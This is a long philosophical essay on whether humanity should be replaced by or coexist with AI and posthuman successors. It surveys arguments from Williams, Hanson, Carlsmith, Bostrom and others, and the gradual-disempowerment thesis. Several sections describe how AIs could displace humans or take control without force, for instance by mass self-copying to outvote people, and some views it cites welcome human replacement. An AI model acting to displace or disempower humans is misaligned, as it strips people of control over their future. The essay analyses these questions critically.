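Williams thinks people can favour humans without believing that we are the most important beings in the universe, though critics often assume otherwise. In his view, nothing is important or unimportant from the point of view of the universe. Humans matter more *to us*, because our ethics comes from us. When firefighters hear that there is a human being in a burning building, they don't ask how intelligent she is before they go in. By contrast, when racists try to justify themselves, they rarely stop at "he's white" and usually add false claims about intelligence or character.

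Singer would protect beings for properties such as self-awareness and rationality rather than for their species. Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because we value them, then we value being human too. If they are better regardless of what anyone values, we seem to be judging from the point of view of the universe again. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that pain is bad whether or not anyone disapproves of it, and that this doesn't require a cosmic order. Grau answers that if some reasons don't depend on what anyone values, one of them could be a reason to care about humanity. Neither side has shown which reasons of this kind exist.

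Williams then imagines that aliens wiser and better than we are land on Earth and conclude that they would improve the universe by removing our prejudices, or by removing us. According to Grau, Williams suggests that the difficult version is the one in which they leave us alive but painlessly take away our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Someone who cares only about properties such as rationality would find it hard to refuse, because her refusal might be one more self-serving bias. Everyone else can refuse out of loyalty to their species, as a small nation may resist a larger one that wants to absorb it. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

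Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. When Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight for the aliens, Singer replied, "you've just met one". But his support depended on the aliens being wiser than us, giving full weight to human interests and having calculated correctly. Nobody who faced real aliens could check all this, so in practice Singer could resist almost any invader. He disagrees with Williams about what we should do if we somehow knew that the aliens were right.

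Williams shows that loyalty to our species makes sense, but loyalty to a race makes sense too. A philosophy teacher's course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable, and why loyalty to our species should need no justification when others do. The invaders may be loyal to their species as well. *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (The Daily Princetonian, 2002) points out that the aliens in *Independence Day* seem to live peacefully together while they plunder one planet after another.

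Williams's comparison with a threatened nation suggests part of an answer. We sympathize with a people that defends its language against a conqueror, but we would condemn it for conquering someone else. Group loyalty is much easier to defend as a reason for self-protection than as an excuse for taking what belongs to others.

Savulescu also objects that species is an arbitrary boundary, because it depends on chromosomes or on who can interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, so he concludes that species does not really matter to us. Grau replies that the relevant idea of a human being is an everyday one, much older than genetics, and that it would include our silicon neighbours.

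This is a good reply to Savulescu, but it may also count some of our successors as human. If beings made of silicon can be human because they have lived among us as friends and colleagues, then perhaps uploads can be too, and even AIs that grew up in human families. Loyalty to humanity would then give us more reason to resist strangers than to resist machines.

Williams also distrusted the impartial standpoint from which someone might judge that the aliens were right. He thought an observer who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that a fair observer would take on the happiness as well. Grau doubts that this would help, and compares the case to Ivan Karamazov's question in Dostoevsky's novel of whether you would agree to build a happy world on the torture of one child. He may be right that no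 sane person could bear to be such an observer, but a judge can weigh victims' interests fairly without feeling all their pain.

### A preference for family

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilize her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to their own, but she thinks they will also want everyone to be free to have such preferences.

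Panickssery accepts very gradual change if each generation produces the next and approves of it. Human evolution from apes was roughly like this. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She thinks she might even be willing to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant if she could reflect on and endorse each step.

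Panickssery describes her preference for humans as hardwired by biology. One commenter replied that the preference for hurting people who oppose you is hardwired too, and that they work hard to suppress it. Biology may explain why we have a preference, but it can't show that we should keep it. Panickssery could defend hers without appealing to biology, though, by arguing that people would want to keep it. Most people would be horrified by a pill that removed their love for their families, but many would gladly take one that removed their spite.

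A bigger problem with comparing humanity to a family is that a mother favours her daughter because she raised her, knows her and has made promises to her. She has no such ties with a stranger on another continent, let alone with somebody born in the year 3000. The comparison therefore gives her a strong reason to protect the people she loves and a much weaker one to want the species to continue. Parents also love adopted children, and many people love their dogs, so love doesn't depend on kinship or species. The commenter thought we might one day create beings we would love more than humans.

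### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. He thought we often have reason to keep such a thing even if we could replace it with something better. Suppose a museum could burn a good painting and receive a slightly better one in exchange. Someone who cared only about total value would accept, but someone who valued the painting would not. Cohen also thought we can value a thing for its connection with us. He had kept an eraser since his first days as a lecturer, and he would have hated to lose it even in exchange for an identical one.

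Bostrom and Ord use their Reversal Test to ask people who oppose a change what is so good about the present state. Cohen argues that people can oppose a change because it would destroy something valuable, even if the present state isn't ideal. Unlike Williams's loyalty, this is a reason outsiders could share. People who will never see a blue whale can want blue whales to survive, and an alien could want humans to survive for the same reason.

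Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh his bias. If a human future were worth 100 and the successors' future 110, the bias might be enough to justify keeping the human one. If the successors' future were worth 10,000, as a successionist may claim, replacing us would gain 9,900, but creating the successors elsewhere would gain the full 10,000 and destroy nothing. The size of the improvement is therefore a reason to find room for the successors, but a reason to remove us only if there is no room elsewhere.

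Conservatives have also defended many things that should have been abolished, such as slavery. Cohen answered that his view protects only what is valuable, and that injustice has no value. Somebody who thinks humanity does far more harm than good, perhaps because of what we do to animals, could accept Cohen's principle and still deny that it protects us.

### A right not to be pushed aside

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander thinks we would be justified in fighting off an imagined alien fleet, however superior the aliens were, because they would have no right to our lives and property. He also says it would be a very strange use of the word "racist" to apply it to Native Americans for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The Native Americans had the same rights to their lives and property, whatever the merits of the colonists.

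This defence is easy to accept because it requires no preference for humans. A woman may defend her house against a burglar even if he is cleverer and happier than she is and gives more to charity. The defence also explains what is wrong with the painless killing that some of the other arguments do not easily rule out.

However, it gives no reason to object to replacement without force. The robots in Moravec's free market only outbid us, so they could respect our property rights while we starved. Someone who objects to that needs to include more rights, such as a right to the means of survival, or give some other reason to care whether humans continue.

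### Descendants who will not resemble us

These defences are less persuasive if a future without AI would not contain people like us either. Robin Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that our biological descendants will also differ greatly from us, so anyone who fears AI descendants needs a reason that does not apply to biological ones. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) quotes Hanson as saying that AIs are "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens. Hanson adds that natural selection favours instincts to support our descendants, even very strange ones.

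The point about natural selection does little to support his argument. Biological selection favours genes that get copied, and AIs carry none of ours, so by that standard leaving the world to them would be a complete failure. We also don't have to want what selection favours. Most men don't donate sperm, for example, even though doing so could spread their genes.

But Hanson's challenge doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of its parents' values. After 45 generations, or about 1,100 years, our descendants would share only about 10% of our values (0.95^45). An AI that shared 10% of our values would be no more alien to us than they would. The figures are invented, but someone from the year 900 would probably be appalled by much of what we do, and few of us wish people then could have prevented it.

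One difference from AI is that nobody in this chain has to live alongside descendants who share few of her values. Each mother's children share 95% of her values, and the descendants who share only 10% arrive a thousand years after her death. If AI brought the same change within ten years, she might see her children's world taken over by minds that cared little about anything she had taught her children. Our biological descendants also displace nobody, because they are the children of the people who came before. In Panickssery's story, the chimpanzees would have had descendants of their own if the llamas had not sterilized them. We can also be far more confident that our descendants will be conscious than that AIs will be.

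Hanson could reply that most of this is a complaint about speed and displacement, not about AI. That seems right. Someone who relies on these differences should have little objection to conscious AIs that developed over many centuries alongside human families who were free to have children. She should also be alarmed by a drug that would change human nature just as much within a decade.

### Carlsmith on otherness and control

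In a series of essays, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to be fair to both Hanson and the people Hanson criticizes. He thinks future AIs may matter morally, and he wants us to approach them with curiosity and gentleness. But he also discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved Alaskan grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them before one killed him. Even if the bears deserved Treadwell's love, he may have been wrong to expect them to return it.

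Carlsmith replies to Hanson that people who worry about AI are afraid it will kill or overpower them. They would object to that from anyone, so their objection is not merely to beings who are different. But he also thinks Yudkowsky's argument about fragile values implies more than its supporters want. If a powerful mind with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, then other people are a threat too, because no two of us have exactly the same values. Anyone who reasons this way may want to control the whole future herself, like the paperclip-making AI she fears.

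He prefers to start from how liberal societies handle deep disagreement. People with different values can share power, keep agreements and leave one another space, while still using force against anyone who attacks them. On this view, a person can defend her life and home without insisting that every distant galaxy reflect her values. The approach gives less guidance where there are no boundaries yet. Nobody owns the stars, and engineers who first train an AI are creating its values, so there are no earlier ones to respect.

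### Whether transhumanists reject humanity

Williams warned that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". He was thinking of people who want to improve humanity until it could justify everything about itself before some higher court. The critic Adam Kirsch makes a related charge in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), which argues that transhumanists and radical environmentalists who would welcome our disappearance belong to the same revolt.

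Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, denies that the two groups are alike. He argues that new forms of life need not wipe out older ones. Bacteria found new places to live after more complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. People with bodies and cultures like ours could likewise live on among posthumans. Even if nobody kept a human body, our values might survive, whereas extinction would prevent all further choices. He claims that most living transhumanists do not regard human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable.

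Ćirković is right that the two groups want different things. A woman who hopes to live for a thousand years and learn every language does not seem to hate humanity. But his argument from biology shows only that older forms can survive. Many have not, including most of the marsupials in Moravec's example. He also says that changing into a posthuman who kept all human values and added more would not count as disappearing. This assumes that a posthuman could keep all those values, which Agar denies because he thinks many of them depend on our being human.

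Ćirković calls it "unsupported nonsense" to argue that AI is the next step in evolution and will therefore exterminate us, and he thinks Hanson's remarks about descendants dispel much of the alarm about AI. The evolutionary argument is bad, but Soares and Christiano do not rely on it. They worry that engineers can't reliably control what AI systems try to do, and regarding those systems as our descendants would not make them safer.

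### What partiality can justify

A mother may rescue her own daughter from a fire before a stranger's son, but she may not push the boy into the fire to help her daughter escape. Likewise, people may refuse to give up their lives, their homes or the chance to have children, even if the beings who want to replace them would be happier. They may also decide not to build such beings. A follower of Shiller would say that decision deprives the world of a great deal of happiness, but most people would not think it wrongs anyone, since an AI that nobody builds does not exist to be wronged.

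Loyalty to humans justifies much less once a conscious AI exists. Williams thought we already have reasons to extend our sympathies to animals, and Grau, who defends his preference for humans, finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing". If a training method caused an AI agony, the fact that the AI wasn't human would be no better an excuse than it is when a pig suffers. Cohen's conservatism would also protect valuable minds of any kind, so a company would have some reason not to delete one just because it had built a better version.

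Preferring humans is hardest to judge when an AI's fair share would leave too little for us. Suppose a company could copy a conscious AI ten billion times in a week. If every copy had the same claim to votes and electricity as a person, the copies would outnumber us and could take control of the world without using force. Out of loyalty to humans, people could reasonably limit how many copies the company made or how much political power the copies had, but that loyalty would not excuse making the copies suffer.

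## Whether humans could stay alongside superior minds

Many transhumanists say people need not fear superior minds, because anyone who wants to keep up can merge with the machines and anyone who doesn't can stay as they are. The second claim is the coexistence view. Both claims depend on what happens when slower minds compete with faster ones for work, energy and land.

### Kurzweil's plan for merging

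Ray Kurzweil gives the most detailed plan for merging in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). It has roughly five steps:

1. Neuroscientists learn how the brain's regions work, well enough to simulate them.
2. In the 2030s, doctors send his blood-cell-sized robots into the brain.
3. The robots link the upper layers of the neocortex, which handles language and abstract thought, to simulated neurons on distant computers.
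4. The person thinks with these extra neurons as she thinks with her own. They improve as computers improve, while her biological brain stays as it was.
5. By about 2045, the artificial part has multiplied her intelligence millions of times.

Kurzweil sees no rival species, because the artificial part of the mind belongs to the person. But her biological brain would soon do very little of her thinking. Suppose the artificial part starts out doing 1% as much thinking as her brain and doubles every year. It would catch up in about seven years, and after seventeen it would do over a thousand times as much. If she then competed for a job with a machine that had the same artificial part and no brain, her brain would add less than 0.1% to what she could do, and it would still need food, sleep and a body.

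Kurzweil's timeline is also awkward, because he expects human-level AI in 2029 but the robots needed to merge with it only in the 2030s. AI would therefore have some years to improve before anybody could merge with it.

### Altman's merge

Sam Altman wants humans to merge with machines mainly to prevent a conflict. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he argues that two species will fight if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so a merge is probably our best case. He thinks it has already begun, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. It might continue with electrodes in our brains, or with everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot. He guesses that without a merge we will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, an image Musk had used three years earlier, and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

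The idea of a merge is too broad to be a plan. A woman whose best friend is a chatbot is still a separate being, and the two could have incompatible aims. Belonging to one species doesn't prevent conflict either, since humans have fought one another for thousands of years over who should rule. A merge would remove the conflict Altman describes only if it gave people and machines compatible aims, and if an AI already had compatible aims, a merge might be unnecessary.

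His other statements range from uploading brains to building ordinary software. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that unless we merge with AI, either we enslave it or it enslaves us. He said he would love the "full-on-crazy version", in which people upload their brains to the cloud. By 2025 he was writing that "the merge happens slowly". On 1 May 2026, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he posted that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, not entities that replace them.

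Émile Torres, who wrote that article, also claims in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that Altman expects AI and the people who merge with it to enslave everyone who refuses. The 2016 remark doesn't support this, because Altman was describing a future without any merge. But none of these statements explains what would happen to people who refused. The Nation quotes a blunter statement from Kurzweil, that if you choose not to upgrade yourself, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". He may mean only that people who refuse treatment for ageing will die at the usual age, but even that would count against staying as we are.

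### The chess argument

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander observes that people have not merged with earlier tools and argues that AI would be harder to merge with than any of them. A brain–computer interface, which passes signals between a brain and a computer, might let you add 7 and 5 by thinking about it, but that is hardly better than holding a calculator. A real merge would require rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours.

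He also argues from chess, where human–computer teams kept their advantage over engines playing alone for only about ten years. In 2005, two amateurs who were good at deciding which engine to trust won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, using ordinary computers and finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters.

That skill loses its value as engines improve. A human helps her team only when she overrules the engine and is right. Suppose she disagrees with it about ten moves in a game. If she is right about four of them and can tell which four, she is a great help. But if the engine improves until she is right about only one and can't tell which, she should accept every move it suggests. The team then plays exactly as well as the engine alone, but more slowly.

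Chess favours Alexander's argument because the rules fix the aim and a computer can practise against itself millions of times. In medicine or politics, people also have to decide what they want, and results may take years, so humans might remain useful for longer than ten years. But deciding what you want doesn't make you more competitive. A company whose AI pursued only profit would earn no less if nobody had considered whether profit was worthwhile.

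Kurzweil could reply that his robots would gradually do the rewiring Alexander thinks necessary. The two would then disagree mainly about timing, since Alexander thinks the technology will come too late to keep anyone competitive. He says a few eccentric rich people might merge with machines later, but they would be only slightly less far behind the machines than everyone else.

### What implants can do in 2026

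Brain implants have improved quickly, though almost entirely for people who cannot move or speak. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, could not talk two years ago. An implant from the BrainGate trial now turns his attempts to speak into a synthetic voice, and he can talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

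Elon Musk's company Neuralink has implanted its device in more than thirty people. In November 2026, American regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the regulators have not approved the implant itself. According to the company's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several participants control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as fast as a healthy person with a mouse. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

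One participant can also use his implant to give orders to Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, which carries out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that this is a prototype and that Neuralink has published no data on its speed or accuracy. It may greatly help a man who can't use his hands, but Grok still runs outside his head, just as it does for someone who types.

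Kurzweil's plan requires signals to pass both ways between brain and computer, with simulated neurons taking part in a person's thoughts. Neuralink's implant mainly records, and has about a thousand electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. In January 2026 OpenAI joined a funding round for Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded and which hopes to reach neurons with ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the round at about $250 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says such interfaces will give people a natural way to interact with AI, a much more modest goal than merging with it into one species.

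### Shedding costly traits

People who stay as they are would face competitors with fewer needs. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argues that the things we value most, such as humour, love, music and play, may stop being useful, even though they evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. He imagines people who pay unconscious programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their decisions, until no conscious experience remains. In another scenario, the winners are conscious but spend all their time on drab, repetitive work.

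In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) compares this process to a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put strands of viral RNA in a dish with everything they needed to copy themselves, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. The strands no longer had to infect anything or build a protective coat, so the shortest and fastest copiers became the most common. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

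Sotala thinks human nature has survived so far because we can't join our minds together, rewrite our desires or copy our best workers. As technology removes each limit, people who take advantage of this can outcompete those who don't. For example, someone who can edit their desires might make themselves slightly happier on a bad day, then do it again, and end up permanently blissful and uninterested in anything else. This example doesn't fit the argument very well, because such a person would probably lose to someone who works.

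The experiment also has a limit that helps Sotala's opponents. Spiegelman's tiny strands could replicate only in his laboratory, where he supplied an enzyme they needed. Stripped-down minds might likewise need somebody to maintain the conditions that let them win, and if people controlled those conditions, they could change them.

The selection argument doesn't require anyone to attack humans. Suppose two groups have equal wealth and each earns 10% a year on it. The first spends four-fifths of this income on food, music and raising children, so its wealth grows by 2% a year. The second wants only growth, so it reinvests everything and its wealth grows by 10% a year.

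| Years | Slower group's wealth | Faster group's wealth | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 32% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 10.8 | 13% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 117 | 2% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 13,781 | 0.05% |

After fifty years the slower group holds about 2% of the total, though it is 2.7 times as rich as when it started. Its members could be better or worse off, depending on what they need to buy. If the price of food and medicine stays the same, they can buy more of both than before. But if both groups rent their land, and each spends the same fraction of its wealth on rent, the slower group's share of the land would also fall from 50% to about 2%.

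The difference in growth might not last for fifty years. If the world's energy use grew by 10% a year, within about a century it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the faster group would have to slow down or expand into space. Slower growth would protect humans' share, but it would also make the land and energy they still held more tempting to the faster group.

Some human traits may also be economically useful, as curiosity is to researchers and trust is to people running companies. One reader of *Technology will destroy human nature* objected that human development has so far gone the other way. Richer societies do have more music and leisure, but they could afford them because output grew faster than the population. If workers could be copied like files, their number could grow as fast as output.

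### Hanson's emulation economy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson predicts what would happen if engineers learned to emulate human brains before they could build comparable AI in any other way. An emulation that does good work could be copied as many times as there are computers to run the copies, so he expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred of the most productive people.

Suppose an emulated engineer earns $50 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. Her owner can profit by running more copies, until competition for work pushes the wage close to $2. A biological engineer who needs $10 an hour to eat can't accept that wage, however good she is. Hanson expects nearly all humans to lose their jobs this way while the economy doubles every month or so.

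He is nevertheless fairly cheerful about it. Humans would start out owning most of the world's capital, and even a small investment would grow very fast. Those who owned shares or land could live comfortably in retirement, away from the crowded cities where the emulations work. Humans who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state. Because the emulations are copies of human minds, he also expects them to laugh and fall in love much as we do, which makes his future less bleak than Bostrom's. However, if editing out a fondness for romance made an emulation even slightly more productive, the selection argument would apply to the emulations too.

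### Losing influence without a takeover

Hanson's retired humans would need a state that protected their investments. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that states would keep protecting them. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to function. The second reason matters more because it holds even when nobody is trying to steer. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work, the money now paid in wages would by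 default go elsewhere. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so a decade of good wages would be weak evidence that they will last.

States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be the same. Soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might obey it. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers.

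People might use one system to repair another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once supported the state with their taxes would depend on it for their food, so the state would gain power over them just when it had less reason to listen to them.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the world, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs. The group growing at 2% in the table suffers relative disempowerment. It would suffer absolute disempowerment only if scarce things such as land became too expensive for it. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant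 than ever but have little influence over the countries around them.

The argument may exaggerate how much protection depends on being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies pay them generous pensions, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But Norway was already a stable democracy and still needs its citizens to work. Pensioners can count on support from younger voters who expect to grow old themselves, whereas an AI would not have that reason to support unemployed humans, because it does not expect to become one.

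*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. But voters who were losing their jobs might force governments to restrict AI long before voters lost the ability to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence those governments and public opinion. If they are right, the outcome depends on a political struggle that people could win, especially if they started early.

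### Torres's case against lasting coexistence

Torres thinks that even posthumans who began as people would keep us around only briefly, because we would be useless to them in science, the economy and politics and would use up resources they wanted.

The conclusion follows only if powerful beings keep only what is useful to them, and people often keep things that aren't. They feed elderly dogs and repair cathedrals they don't worship in. The first posthumans would also have unmodified parents, friends and perhaps children. A man who uploaded his mind and still loved his mother would not want anyone to get rid of her to save electricity.

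Human behaviour towards other animals is only partly encouraging. We protect mountain gorillas, but only about a thousand are left. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that wild mammals make up about 4% of all mammals by weight, while livestock make up 60%. Most wild species lost their land to people who had nothing against them. If posthumans treated us as we treat gorillas, humanity might survive in a few pleasant parks, but most people now alive, or their descendants, would have no place there.

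Affection might not last either. After several centuries of enhancement, the uploaded man might no longer love his mother, and the other humans on Earth would be distant relatives of people he could barely remember. Torres also reports that some transhumanists have moral reasons for preferring a world without us, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Posthumans who agreed might believe that getting rid of us was for our own good.

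Torres gives good reasons to doubt that people could count on surviving by being useful to superior minds, but weaker reasons to think that nothing else would save them.

### What could protect a slower species

Posthumans could protect humans with the least sacrifice by leaving them a small share of a vast economy. If eight billion people used as much energy per head as Americans do now, they would need about 80 terawatts, which is less than a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Posthumans who built their solar collectors elsewhere could therefore leave humans the whole planet and give up almost none of the Sun's energy.

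Yudkowsky answered this argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault can easily afford $77, but he won't send it to you just because you ask. Being able to give something up easily is not a reason to give it. Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might care about us very slightly, and that this might be enough because sparing us would take so little of its resources. The argument that humans need only a small share therefore assumes that whoever controls the rest cares about us at least a little or gains something from leaving us alone. It also assumes that they can reach space before they need what is on Earth.

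Property and law might protect people even from beings that didn't care about them. Hanson observes that workers rarely vote to seize the savings of the retired, who could do little to stop them. The same laws protect the workers' own savings. AIs that traded with one another would also need secure property, and an AI that saw others rob humans might worry about being robbed too.

This reply assumes that AIs could not easily make an exception for us. People have made such exceptions before, as when the United States broke treaties with Native American nations and took their land while still enforcing contracts between settlers, who did not conclude that their own farms were at risk. The law would also protect only what people already had. According to the World Inequality Report 2022, the poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth, so even if AIs respected property perfectly,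 billions of people would have very little once their labour was worthless. They would need to secure a share of the new wealth while they still had the power to demand it.

The most direct protection would be an AI, aligned with human interests, that enforced a reserve, stopping other minds from taking the Earth but letting them do as they liked elsewhere. In his own answer to the selection argument, Bostrom similarly proposes a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level that could control evolution. A world government or a lasting agreement between AIs could also do this. Selection favours those who shed traits that put them at a disadvantage only while nobody restrains them, so a strong enough enforcer would stop the slower group in the table from losing its land, even if its share of everything else kept falling.

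Sotala expects all such efforts to fail, because AIs that don't have to respect human life may defeat those that do. A large lead would delay this failure for a long time. Suppose the enforcer starts with 99 times the resources of its rivals but grows by 9% a year while they grow by 10%, because it spends part of its income on protecting humans. Its rivals would need about 500 years to catch up. The enforcer could prevent them from ever catching up by using its early advantage to limit their growth.

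An enforcer would have to be aligned before it became that powerful, and stay aligned while it grew and rewrote itself. It would also have to detect every serious rival, including any built by humans inside the reserve, so it might have to watch the humans closely and forbid some kinds of research. If it misjudged what they needed, they could complain but could not overrule it.

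## Good lives without human control

An AI that protected humans on a reserve might never misjudge what they needed. It could give everyone good health, plenty of money and the freedom to have children, while making every major decision on Earth. It would have killed no one, and humanity would survive, but people might have nothing worth doing and would have no say in what happened next.

### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

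In 2008 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts on "Fun Theory", which asks what kind of future people would actually enjoy. He took up George Orwell's complaint that writers can't seem to describe a utopia where anybody would want to live. Yudkowsky thinks this is partly because they imagine hearing the good news instead of living with it. A woman exhausted by her job would be delighted to learn that she never had to work again, but she might feel differently on an ordinary day ten years later.

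Above all, Yudkowsky wants people to face real challenges. If machines did all the work, people could play computer games, but good games take effort. One programmer would be making games harder while another wrote software to get players past the hard parts. It would be simpler to tell everyone that they had won. He concludes that people need better problems rather than a life without any.

The problems also have to keep changing. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man who lives as a program edits himself to love carving table legs and has made more than 160,000 of them. He is content but learns almost nothing from each new leg. Yudkowsky thinks a good life should keep bringing deeper kinds of novelty.

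People's choices have to matter too. If a superintelligence always stepped in with a better answer, people's decisions would make no difference to how their lives went. Yudkowsky suggested that it could instead improve the rules people live under and then leave them to succeed or fail. People already live this way under nature's rules, which are much harsher.

The difficulty is that the superintelligence would have chosen the new rules. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that someone with unlimited power can't plead necessity, because they could always make an exception for the person a rule would hurt. When a climber breaks her leg today, usually nobody could have prevented it. A superintelligence running the world could have caught her but didn't. She might accept that as part of real climbing, but she would probably want a say in how dangerous the mountains should be.

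Yudkowsky also thinks people do better when far greater minds don't overshadow them. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humans live in pleasant luxury on ships and artificial worlds run by vastly more intelligent Minds, but they are no longer the main characters in their own civilization. Yudkowsky did not claim that people can't be happy like this, only that it would be better to avoid it. He therefore hoped that the first superintelligence would not be a person at all. Just as nobody feels outclassed by gravity, people might not feel outclassed by a powerful process that had no experiences.

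That might spare people's pride, but it would not restore their power to decide. A doctor whose diagnosis never matters is redundant whether or not the machine that replaced her is conscious.

### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom, who argued that it could be good for most people to become posthuman, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would do all day if technology could solve every practical problem without them. He calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it the lesser problem. People could fill their time with hobbies and self-improvement, but much of that also has a practical purpose, and technology could make the effort unnecessary. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy". For example, a pill could keep you fit without exercise, an AI could choose things you'd like better than you could yourself, and a machine could put a language into your brain without study.

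He thinks five kinds of value could survive it:

- pleasure, which technology could make much greater;
- rich experience, such as the appreciation of beauty;
- activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as dancing;
- artificial purpose, in which people adopt a goal in order to have something to pursue;
- social and cultural ties, which can give a person a reason to do something herself.

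The first three can make a life enjoyable without giving it a purpose. Golf is an example of artificial purpose. A golfer wants the ball in the hole only if she gets it there with a club, so a robot that carried it there wouldn't help her. The last kind of value doesn't require anyone to invent a goal. If a widow promised her husband that she would tend his grave, a robot gardener couldn't fulfill that promise for her, even if it kept the grave neater.

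### Whether games can replace being needed

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and thought people in a utopia would do nothing but play games. But near the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), his hero foresees that some of them would decide such lives were hardly worth living. They would persuade themselves that handmade houses were better than machine-made ones, and that long-solved scientific problems needed solving again.

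A golfer who misses a putt can try again and nobody is worse off, but a nurse who forgets a dose may harm her patient, and this is part of why her work matters to her. Work in a simulated hospital couldn't matter to her in the same way. A superintelligence could make her needed again by letting real patients fall ill, but that would be monstrous, and no decent nurse would want it.

Some evidence suggests that free time is not enough for a good life. In 1931 and 1932 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and their colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, and the library had stopped charging them, yet it lent only about half as many books as before. But the villagers were poor and frightened about the future, whereas people in Bostrom's utopia would be rich. Many retired people with good pensions manage very well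 without jobs.

AI might spoil the games too, but a game survives as long as the players care who wins among themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Anthropic's AI, Claude, to improve the computer-assisted speed record for finishing *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never tried to set a record in this game, but held the world record after a couple of days of prompting. That would discourage anyone who had spent years on it. But chess players have known for decades that a computer can beat them all, and millions of them still play.

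The best reply to the objection is that people need one another for more than services. If a girl wants her father to come to her school play, a better-informed spectator can't take his place. She needs him because he is her father, and he knows that she does. This kind of need could survive even if machines did every job better than people, and many parents already find more purpose in meeting it than in their work.

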